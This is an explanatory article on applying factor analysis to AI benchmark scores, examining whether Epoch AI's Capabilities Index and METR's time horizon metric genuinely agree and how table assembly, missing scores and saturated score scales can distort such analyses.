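# Factor analysis of AI benchmark scores as a test of whether progress metrics measure the same thing

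## What factor analysis does with benchmark scores, and why it is used to check progress metrics

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for describing many correlated measurements with a small number of underlying dimensions. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study scores on mental tests. Researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems or several thousand exam questions. An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, so scores on dozens of benchmarks may hold far less independent information than the number of benchmarks would imply.

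A single benchmark stops being informative about the pace of AI progress once the best models get nearly everything right. Two organisations have therefore built metrics with no maximum value, and both show fast progress. The metrics might confirm each other, but they might also rise together because of a common cause or a shared flaw.

### Two metrics without a ceiling

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Models score higher if they do well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the units are arbitrary and only differences between models are meaningful.

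The second is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

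Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), give a doubling time of about four months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who set out the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the best models' ECI scores rise each year by roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that the two metrics track each other closely across models.

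Indices of this kind now inform important claims about AI progress. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much Anthropic speeds up its own research with AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR measured progress with Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That result is important if the index measures general capability, but it needs a different interpretation if the index measures something narrower that happens to correlate with capability.

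Psychologists say that a measure has convergent validity when it agrees with a different measure of the same thing. The measures need to be different because two similar ones could share the same fault. If two thermometers of different designs both show 30 degrees, probably neither is faulty, but both could still be hanging in the sun.

Some possible errors affect only one metric. METR has to estimate how long each task takes a human, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis accounting for the uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ECI does not depend on human completion times, so agreement with it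 is some reassurance on this point. However, the ECI includes scores that developers publish themselves, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might choose which scores to publish to flatter their models.

Both metrics could also share other errors, because nearly all their tasks have answers that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this selects for well-defined work, and that forecasts based on METR's horizons, including those extended with ECI scores, overstate what AI can do on messy real projects. Training may add to the problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where success is easy to check, but it is harder to apply elsewhere. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that in one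 of them models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Both metrics could therefore climb quickly on checkable work while ability at other kinds of work lags behind, and their agreement would not reveal the gap.

### The score table and the one-factor model

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores that has one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) assembled a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of its cells were empty.

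An analyst usually begins by standardising each column, which means subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of +1 is one standard deviation better than the average model in the table. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average, over models, of the product of their standardised scores. It is +1 when the two columns are identical after standardising, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

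The one-factor model splits every score in two:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. The other symbols are:

- $f_i$, the factor score: the position of model $i$ on a single unobserved dimension, scaled to have variance 1.
- $\lambda_j$, the loading: how strongly scores on benchmark $j$ move with that dimension.
- $u_{ij}$, the specific part: whatever the dimension does not cover, such as a skill that only this benchmark needs, an unlucky prompt or a grading error.

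The model assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. The loading $\lambda_j$ therefore equals the correlation between benchmark $j$ and the factor, and $\lambda_j^2$ is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The assumption also implies that the correlation between any two benchmarks $j$ and $k$ equals the product of their loadings, $\lambda_j \lambda_k$.

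A one-factor model can be tested because it predicts that the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation should be 0.72. If the observed correlation is 0.85 instead, something besides the factor links the two benchmarks. Perhaps both consist of mathematics problems.

A dimension is a general factor when nearly all benchmarks load positively on it and it explains most of the variation they share. A residual is a model's actual score on a benchmark minus the score the general factor predicts. For example, if a model has a factor score of 1.5 and a benchmark has a loading of 0.8, the predicted score is 1.2. If the model actually scored 0.7, its residual is −0.5, so it did worse on this benchmark than its general level would suggest. One such residual may be noise, but residuals with the same sign on five related benchmarks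 are harder to dismiss as noise.

The ECI has the same structure, but with an S-shaped curve in place of the straight line. It gives each model one number for capability and treats everything else as deviation. For simplicity, Ho and colleagues assume that one number is enough, though they write that this "is of course not the case." *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* drops this assumption and gives each model four abilities. Factor analysis is a way to find out how much information a single number loses, and in which direction.

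### Spearman's finding, and a population of products

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, so someone above average on one tends to be above average on the rest. He proposed that a single underlying variable, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explains this. The correlations have held up across test batteries and populations, though researchers still dispute what they mean. In Krakauer's summary of the literature, a single dimension typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human scores.

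AI benchmarks show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer computed 28 correlations among eight benchmarks. All were positive, and they averaged 0.82. The weakest, 0.42, was between WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

But the comparison with people is limited, because AI models are not, as Krakauer puts it, independent draws from a distribution. People who take a mental test are a sample from a natural population. Developers, however, design each AI model to improve on the last, train them all on overlapping collections of internet text, and know in advance which benchmarks buyers and journalists will look at. In a table that runs from 2019 to 2025, the late models score higher than the early ones on every benchmark, and that alone produces high correlations.

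### Why a large first component explains little

Reports on benchmark tables often lead with the share of variance that the first principal component explains. This component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variance in those scores.

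A simple case shows where such a figure comes from. Let there be $p$ benchmarks, and let every pair correlate at the same positive value $r$. The correlation matrix then has 1 on the diagonal and $r$ everywhere else, so each row adds up to $1 + (p-1)r$. By symmetry the first component weights all benchmarks equally, and its variance is exactly that row sum. Each standardised benchmark has variance 1, so the total is $p$, and the first component explains

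$$\frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

With four benchmarks and $r = 0.7$, the first component explains 3.1/4, or 77.5%, of the variance, and the other three explain 7.5% each. These percentages depend only on the number of benchmarks and their correlation, so the 77.5% adds no information to the 0.7.

Real correlations differ, but the formula works well if $r$ is their average. Krakauer split the models into four periods and ran the analysis on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

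| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share in Krakauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79.0% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 79.8% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57.3% | 64% |

The last row misses because its correlations are very uneven. In that situation the formula gives a minimum: it is what an equally weighted sum would explain, and the first component, having the best possible weights, cannot do worse. (With four models in the row, neither figure deserves much trust.)

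Percentages from different tables are hard to compare because the formula depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on $r$. If $r$ stays at 0.7, the first component explains 85% of the variance with two benchmarks, 77.5% with four, 73% with ten and about 71% with forty. With four uncorrelated benchmarks, it would still explain 25%. A drop from 77.5% to 73% could therefore mean that models have become more specialised, or only that the second table has six more benchmarks.

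The first component does not show what produced the correlation of 0.7, because at least three different mechanisms would give the same table.

The first is a single ability, as the phrase "general factor" suggests. If one ability underlies all four benchmarks, and each benchmark has a loading of about 0.84 on it (the square root of 0.7), every pair correlates at 0.7.

Suppose instead that the table holds equal numbers of models from two generations, and that the four benchmarks are uncorrelated within each generation, so a model that is good at mathematics is no more likely than others of its generation to be good at programming. The new generation's average on every benchmark is three within-generation standard deviations higher. When the averages differ by $d$ of these standard deviations, the correlation between any two benchmarks in the pooled table is $(d^2/4)/(1 + d^2/4)$, which is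 0.69 for $d = 3$. The first component explains 77% of the variance, and its scores mostly separate old models from new.

The third mechanism goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who objected to Spearman's reading in 1916. If each benchmark draws on a random 70% of a large pool of small, unrelated skills, any two benchmarks share about 70% of the skills each needs. Their scores then correlate at about 0.7, provided all skills count equally. The average over many skills behaves like a single ability, even though no such ability exists in this example.

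So a first component that explains 77.5% of the variance could appear whether or not the benchmarks share one underlying ability, and it could also appear because scores rise with model release date. Krakauer similarly distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a cause, and a researcher can accept the first while rejecting the second. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the related criticism that the factors extracted when factor analysis is applied to AI are not easy to interpret.

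The same goes for the two progress metrics. Add the ECI and the time horizon to the table as two more columns, and both would probably load heavily on the first component, whichever of the three mechanisms was at work. Their agreement becomes more informative if it survives the removal of what all benchmarks share. Among models of similar general capability and similar age, does the one with the higher index also have the longer horizon? An analyst who wants to get that far has to take several steps first:

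1. Assemble the table, and decide which models and benchmarks belong in it and what to do about empty cells.
2. Correct the score scale, since percentages bunch together near 0 and 100.
3. Extract the dimensions, as principal components or as common factors, which treat each benchmark's own error separately.
4. Choose how many dimensions to keep, and how to orient them so that they have a readable meaning.
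5. Test whether model size or release date accounts for the first one.
6. Compute the residuals and look for patterns in them: by subject, by the effect of reasoning training, by whether the tasks are long and agentic (the model acts over many steps), and by developer.
7. Only then compare the two progress metrics, and judge how much their agreement adds.

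## Assembling the table of models and benchmarks

Public benchmark results are scattered across release posts, technical reports and leaderboards, and most models have no score on most benchmarks. How an analyst combines these results into one table affects the correlations between benchmarks, and therefore the factors.

### Rows: what counts as one model

Many recent models reason in text before they answer, and the user can set the level of reasoning effort. A model run at low, medium and high effort gets three sets of scores, which could be one row in the table or three.

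Listing one model at three settings would add three nearly identical rows, and the model would count three times in every correlation. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a table to predict missing scores and kept one row per model, typically at the setting its developer features. Otherwise they could have read a missing score almost directly off another row for the same model. Fine-tuned copies of one base model cause the same problem.

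Epoch AI also keeps one row per model for the ECI, but it takes the highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and providers, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The row may not describe any single setting, since the best mathematics and writing scores can come from different settings. Taking the maximum also favours models that people have tested often, because scores vary from run to run and the best of five results tends to be higher than a single result.

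Many entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, combine a model with software written specially for that benchmark. Ho and colleagues left these entries out. Such entries rarely have scores on other benchmarks, and their one high score could make them look more capable in general than they are.

### Columns: who chose the benchmarks

Factor analysis can only find dimensions that the benchmarks in the table cover. If the table has twelve mathematics benchmarks and one writing benchmark, the general factor will lean towards mathematics, and most of the variation specific to writing will look like noise. Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head votes, because the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their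 selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

The ECI has grown from 41 benchmarks to 59 on Epoch AI's current list, and one of them is METR's time horizon. The current index therefore depends partly on METR's estimates of human completion times, and some of the agreement between the two metrics is built in. A fair comparison requires refitting the index without the time horizon, which was not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used.

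Benchmarks can also become prominent because the best models fail them. Greg Burnham suspects such a selection effect in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). Suppose a researcher tries fifty tasks and publishes the three on which the strongest model scores below weaker ones. Those three will correlate weakly or negatively with the rest of the table, although the other 47 may follow the general factor closely. Publishing only those three makes the general factor look weaker than it is.

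Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time with a random portion of the benchmarks removed. The median estimate of how fast the best models improve was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So no small group of benchmarks drives the trend. But the subsets all come from the same pool, so this test can't detect a bias in the pool itself.

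### One benchmark split into two

Suppose the creators of a 500-question benchmark publish it as two benchmarks of 250 questions each. Every model now has two nearly equal scores instead of one. Ho and colleagues point out that their method, which minimises the squared errors over all scores, would in effect give the benchmark double weight, even though the questions are the same.

Principal components have the same weakness. With three uncorrelated benchmarks, each component explains a third of the variance. Splitting one benchmark into halves that correlate at 0.9 gives four columns, and the two halves form a component with variance 1.9, which explains 1.9/4, or 47.5%, of the total. This component is one benchmark counted twice, though a reader might mistake it for a general factor. In a common-factor model, the halves would correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings, and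 the analysis might report a residual factor that reflects only the split.

Real tables contain milder versions of this. The ECI's list has four columns for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The columns cover two levels of difficulty, each in an old and a corrected version. Epoch AI uses only the corrected score when a model has both versions, but a model can still have two FrontierMath scores, one for each level.

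*BenchScope* (2026) tested how dropping a redundant benchmark affects a ranking of models based on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so including both counts nearly the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the ranking as a whole (0.946 on Kendall's measure, where 1 means an identical order), but the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) re-ranked 55 models using different combinations of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE, and found that six different models could rank first, depending on the combination.

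One remedy is Nash averaging, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It is a game-theoretic way of weighting tasks that adjusts automatically for redundant ones. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) describes a method in which the analyst defines how similar any two tasks are, and near-copies share their weight. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one column per family of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues would prefer to work with individual questions, which would make the split irrelevant, but only the average score is available for many benchmarks.

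### Cells: whose scores to use

Two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark and get very different scores. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the gap to differences in settings. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between identical runs, which can be 1 to 3 points according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

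*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Independent runs with uniform settings are easier to compare, but they're expensive, and developers' own reports fill many more cells. The ECI uses Epoch AI's own runs for 13 of its 59 benchmarks, outside leaderboards for 32, and developers' reports for 14, most of which are older tests such as MMLU. Zeng and Papailiopoulos relied more heavily on developers, and preferred the release post to the leaderboard when sources disagreed. They report that roughly half of their scores come from outside the model's own developer,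 but also that about four in five come from developers' own materials. Both figures can be right only if the larger one includes tables in which developers list their rivals' scores.

Developers can also leave out unflattering scores, as *GardenBench* (2026) notes. If a developer tests a model on 30 benchmarks and publishes only the 20 results that are best relative to the model's general level, the table will overstate the model's factor score. It will also make the model look more evenly capable than it is, because the missing scores have large negative residuals. If many developers do this, the general factor will look stronger than it is.

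Ho and colleagues looked for this in 19 recent benchmarks, nine of which had scores publicly reported by leading developers. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those nine than on the other ten, about a fifth of a year of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37). This is some evidence against a large bias, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate one.

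### How many models two benchmarks share

A correlation between two benchmarks can only use models that have a score on both. To measure how well the benchmarks in its collection agree, Epoch AI therefore used only a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so the benchmarks agreed almost as well across categories as within them.

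Epoch AI's write-up is inconsistent in two places. The summary gives 17 benchmarks, while the analysis gives 15. The analysis also swaps the two medians, so that benchmarks from different categories appear to agree better than those from the same category. Epoch AI's newsletter gives 15 benchmarks, with medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. The newsletter's figures are probably correct, since the summary also has the higher median within categories.

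Epoch AI used Spearman's rank correlation because scores on benchmarks of different difficulty rarely have a straight-line relation. This method replaces each score with the model's rank before computing the correlation. Suppose four models score 20, 50, 80 and 95 on an easy benchmark and 1, 3, 20 and 70 on a hard one. Both benchmarks put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.83. The disadvantage is that ranks ignore distances, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of forty.

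Five shared models is also a low minimum. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 14 have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ranking, so two unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.7 by chance about 12% of the time. A median over many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any single pair, but Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates also raises the correlations.

### Empty cells

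Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of their table was empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and 92.4% of their table was empty.

The simplest remedy is to drop models and benchmarks with few scores. The ECI requires at least 4 scores per model, and Burnham required 8. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required 15 per model and 8 per benchmark, which left an 84 × 133 table that was still 77% empty. Raising the minimum for benchmarks to 16 would have cut it to 53 × 53, with just over half the cells empty. Dropping models also changes the population, since those that remain are mostly recent and well known.

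The reason for a gap matters as much as the number of gaps. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests estimation methods under the three cases that statisticians distinguish:

- **Missing completely at random:** the gap has nothing to do with any score, as when a server fails during a test.
- **Missing at random:** despite the name, the gap may follow a pattern, but only one that the observed data explain. An example is a benchmark whose creators test only models that already score well elsewhere.
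- **Missing not at random:** the gap depends on the missing score itself, as when a developer hides a bad result.

Standard principal component analysis needs a complete table, so analysts often fill the gaps with estimates (imputation). Burnham used nearest neighbours, filling each gap with the average score on that benchmark of the five models whose other scores were most similar, and giving closer models more weight. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a form of low-rank completion, which assumes that a few dimensions determine the whole table. They first filled each gap with the benchmark's average and extracted the first principal component. They then replaced the filled-in values with that component's predictions, and repeated the extraction and replacement until the values settled. Finally,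 they extracted three components from the completed table.

Imputation of this kind can create the structure that the analysis then reports. Take two standardised benchmarks, A and B, whose true correlation is $r$. Every model has a score on A, but only a share $q$, chosen at random, has a score on B. The analyst fills each gap in B with the best linear prediction from A, which is $r$ times the model's score on A. The filled-in values lie exactly on a straight line, with none of the scatter of real scores. The covariance between the columns is still $r$, but the variance of B shrinks from 1 to $q + (1-q)r^2$, so the correlation in the completed table is

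$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{q + (1-q)r^2}}$$

If $r = 0.5$ and a quarter of the models have a real score on B, the correlation rises to 0.76. The first component's share of the variance rises from 75% to 88%, although the analyst has added no information. Filling the gaps with B's average instead lowers the correlation to $r\sqrt{q}$, or 0.25. With few gaps, neither method makes much difference.

In practice, the analyst also has to estimate $r$ from limited data. *Multiple imputation for continuous variables using a Bayesian principal component analysis* (2014) warns that repeatedly filling in missing values with principal components overfits, especially when the variables are weakly related or many values are missing. One remedy is regularisation, which shrinks the predictions when evidence is weak. Another is multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the table several times with plausible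 values that include random scatter, then checks how much the results vary.

An analyst can also measure the distortion directly. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), on university grades, describes a simulation that deletes and imputes cells in complete artificial tables with a known first component, then checks whether that component's share of the variance changes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead hid real scores and predicted them, with a median error of 4.6 points. This is good evidence that the table is predictable, but they could hide only published scores, so the result may not apply to the scores that developers left out.

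The alternative is to leave the gaps empty. Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the 1,324 observed scores and ignore the empty cells. Likelihood methods for factor analysis can do the same by calculating how probable each model's observed scores are under a given set of loadings. This avoids the artificial correlation in the example above, but the benchmarks still need enough models in common to link them, and the approach doesn't correct for scores that are missing because they were bad.

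### What to disclose

Batzner and colleagues designed a common format for evaluation results, with fields for who ran the test, on which model, with what settings and by what metric. Much of this is currently unavailable: 96.5% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lack at least one detail needed to reproduce them. A published factor analysis must disclose these details where they exist, and also:

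- which models it includes, and how it treats effort settings and fine-tuned copies
- which benchmarks it includes, who chose them, and which of them overlap
- whether each score comes from the developer or an independent run, and which score the analyst used when sources disagreed
- what share of the cells has a score, and how many models each pair of benchmarks has in common
- how it handles empty cells, and whether the main result holds without imputation
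- whether any column is itself one of the metrics under comparison, or an input to one

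## Floors, ceilings and curved score scales

The next step is to correlate the table's columns. A benchmark score is a percentage, so it can't keep rising as models improve. Strong models bunch just below 100%, or lower if the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes. Weak models bunch near zero, or near the 25% they would get by guessing on a test with four answer options. The ordinary correlation measures how close two columns come to a straight-line relation, and bunching makes that relation curved, so two benchmarks that depend on exactly the same ability can correlate well below 1.

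### How one ability can look like two

In a simple example, four models have abilities 0, 2, 4 and 6, and four benchmarks have difficulties 0, 2, 4 and 6. Each score is $\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at $x = 0$. The example has no noise and no second skill.

| Model's ability | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 6 |
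|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50.0% |

The benchmarks with difficulties 0 and 4 correlate at only 0.76. The easier one separates the two weakest models by 38 points and the two strongest by less than 2. The harder one separates the two weakest by 10 points and the two strongest by 38. The easiest and hardest benchmarks correlate at 0.59, while benchmarks next to each other in difficulty correlate at 0.92 or more.

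A principal component analysis of this table finds two dimensions. The first component explains 87% of the variance, and every benchmark has a loading of at least 0.89 on it. The second explains 12%, and its loadings of +0.45, +0.21, −0.21 and −0.45 follow the benchmarks' order of difficulty. Psychologists call this a difficulty factor. In a real table, the easy benchmarks might be quizzes and the hard ones research problems, and an analyst could easily name the second dimension "knowledge versus reasoning".

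On the second component, the two middle models score +0.70, and the weakest and strongest both score −0.70. Plotted against the first component, the models form an arch, because the second component is a curved function of the first. If the second component measured a separate skill, some models of similar general level would usually score far apart on it. The arch is a good reason to check the score scale before naming the factor, but it doesn't prove that this is a difficulty factor, since mid-level models could share a speciality.

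The logit transform removes the curve. It replaces a score $p$, written as a fraction, with

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the inverse of the logistic function, so it recovers ability minus difficulty. The scores on the benchmark with difficulty 0 become 0, 2, 4 and 6, and those on the benchmark with difficulty 4 become −4, −2, 0 and 2. The columns now differ by a constant, so they correlate at 1, and the second component disappears. The difference in difficulty is unchanged, so the curvature must have produced the extra factor.

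Older benchmarks also tend to be easier, so a difficulty factor is hard to distinguish from a contrast between old and new tests. The "Legacy QA" axis in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* consists mainly of old, largely saturated question-answering tests, which is a reason to interpret it cautiously.

### The curve behind the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the S-shaped curve built in. Ho and colleagues model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

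$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

- $C_m$ is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the slope, or how quickly scores rise around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow one.

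Taking the logit of both sides gives $\alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$, which is linear in $C_m$. The ECI is therefore a one-factor model of logit scores, in which the slope $\alpha_b$ is the loading.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

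Real tables cover a much wider range than 13 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130, and Epoch AI's profile of Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, most models in such a table will score near the floor or the ceiling, so the distortion in the four-model example is not an extreme case.

The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. The logits are 1.27 and −1.45, a difference of 2.72. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.3, FrontierMath would be about 9 ECI points harder. A model that took only FrontierMath and scored 50% would then be about 9 points more capable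 than one with the same score that took only OTIS Mock AIME. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit needs several shared models for each benchmark. If no chain of shared models connected two groups of benchmarks, one group and its models could be shifted up or down the scale together and the fit would be just as good.

Ho and colleagues estimated all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that minimised the squared errors over their 1,324 scores. A small penalty discouraged extreme values. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the model has 253 free parameters, so there are about five scores per parameter. It explains 86% of the variance in scores, and the typical error is about 10 percentage points.

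### Anchors and the meaning of a point

The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences $C_m - D_b$ unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose two values. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

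Different anchors would change every published number, but not the order of the models or the ratio between two rates of progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's in-house index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 therefore doesn't depend on the anchors.

The apparent pace of progress could still depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This holds only if the logistic curve is the right one. An analyst could stretch the upper half of the capability scale and adjust every benchmark's curve to match, without changing the predicted scores. The models would keep the same order, but progress would look faster towards the end.

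Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 87% of the variance, about the same as the logistic curve, and predicted scores left out of the fit about as well. Their data therefore don't show which shape is right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the broader point that acceleration is only meaningful on a scale with consistent intervals. A benchmark score has consistent intervals as a score, but equal steps in score need not be equal steps in the ability behind it. Anyone who reports an acceleration in the ECI should therefore check that it still appears when a different curve is used.

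### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the fit has to extrapolate to the point where a model would score 50%.

Two models in Epoch AI's data show how fragile a difficulty estimate based on low scores can be. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 nano (ECI 138.8) scored 8% and GPT-5 mini (ECI 142.0) scored 19%. The logistic curve through these two points has a slope of about 0.32 and a difficulty of 146.6. If GPT-5 nano had scored four points higher, the estimated difficulty would rise by 3.8 to 150.4, but if it had scored four points lower, the estimate would fall by only 2.0 to 144.6. More models would make the estimate steadier, but some asymmetry would remain, because a benchmark on which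 the best model scores 19% must have a difficulty above that model's ECI, while low scores alone set no firm upper limit.

Mistakes in the answer key add to the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the original version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers. If the highest possible score was therefore 57%, the two scores above correspond to 14% and 33% of what a perfect model could get. The estimated difficulty falls from 146.6 to 143.9. (This is only an illustration, because the ECI values themselves come from a fit that includes the uncorrected scores.)

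Epoch AI fits everything jointly, so later scores on a new benchmark can change its estimated difficulty, and therefore the ECI of models whose own scores haven't changed.

### How much a score near the limit is worth

A score near either limit says little about capability, because a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score. *A benchmark is a sensor* turns this into a calculation: with a benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise level, one can work out how precisely a score determines a model's ECI. If scores scatter around the curve with standard deviation $s$, the uncertainty in capability is roughly

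$$\frac{s}{\alpha_b \, p(1-p)}$$

because $\alpha_b \, p(1-p)$ is the steepness of the logistic curve at score $p$. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and an assumed noise of 5 percentage points, a score of 50% fixes the ECI to within about 1 point either way. A score of 95% fixes it only to within 5.

That calculation assumes equal noise everywhere on the scale, as the original least-squares fit also does. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a new version of the index based on a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best estimate. The stated reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. As Epoch AI documents it, the curve is the same, but the noise now shrinks towards the limits:

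$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the expected score, and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If $\sigma_b$ is 5 points, the noise at 95% is 2.2 points, and the score determines the ECI to within about 2.2 points instead of 5. So the new version takes more information from nearly saturated benchmarks. This is right for the noise from drawing a limited number of questions, which does shrink in this way. It is less clearly right for differences in the evaluation software or mistakes in the answer key, which can lower a model's score by several points at any level.

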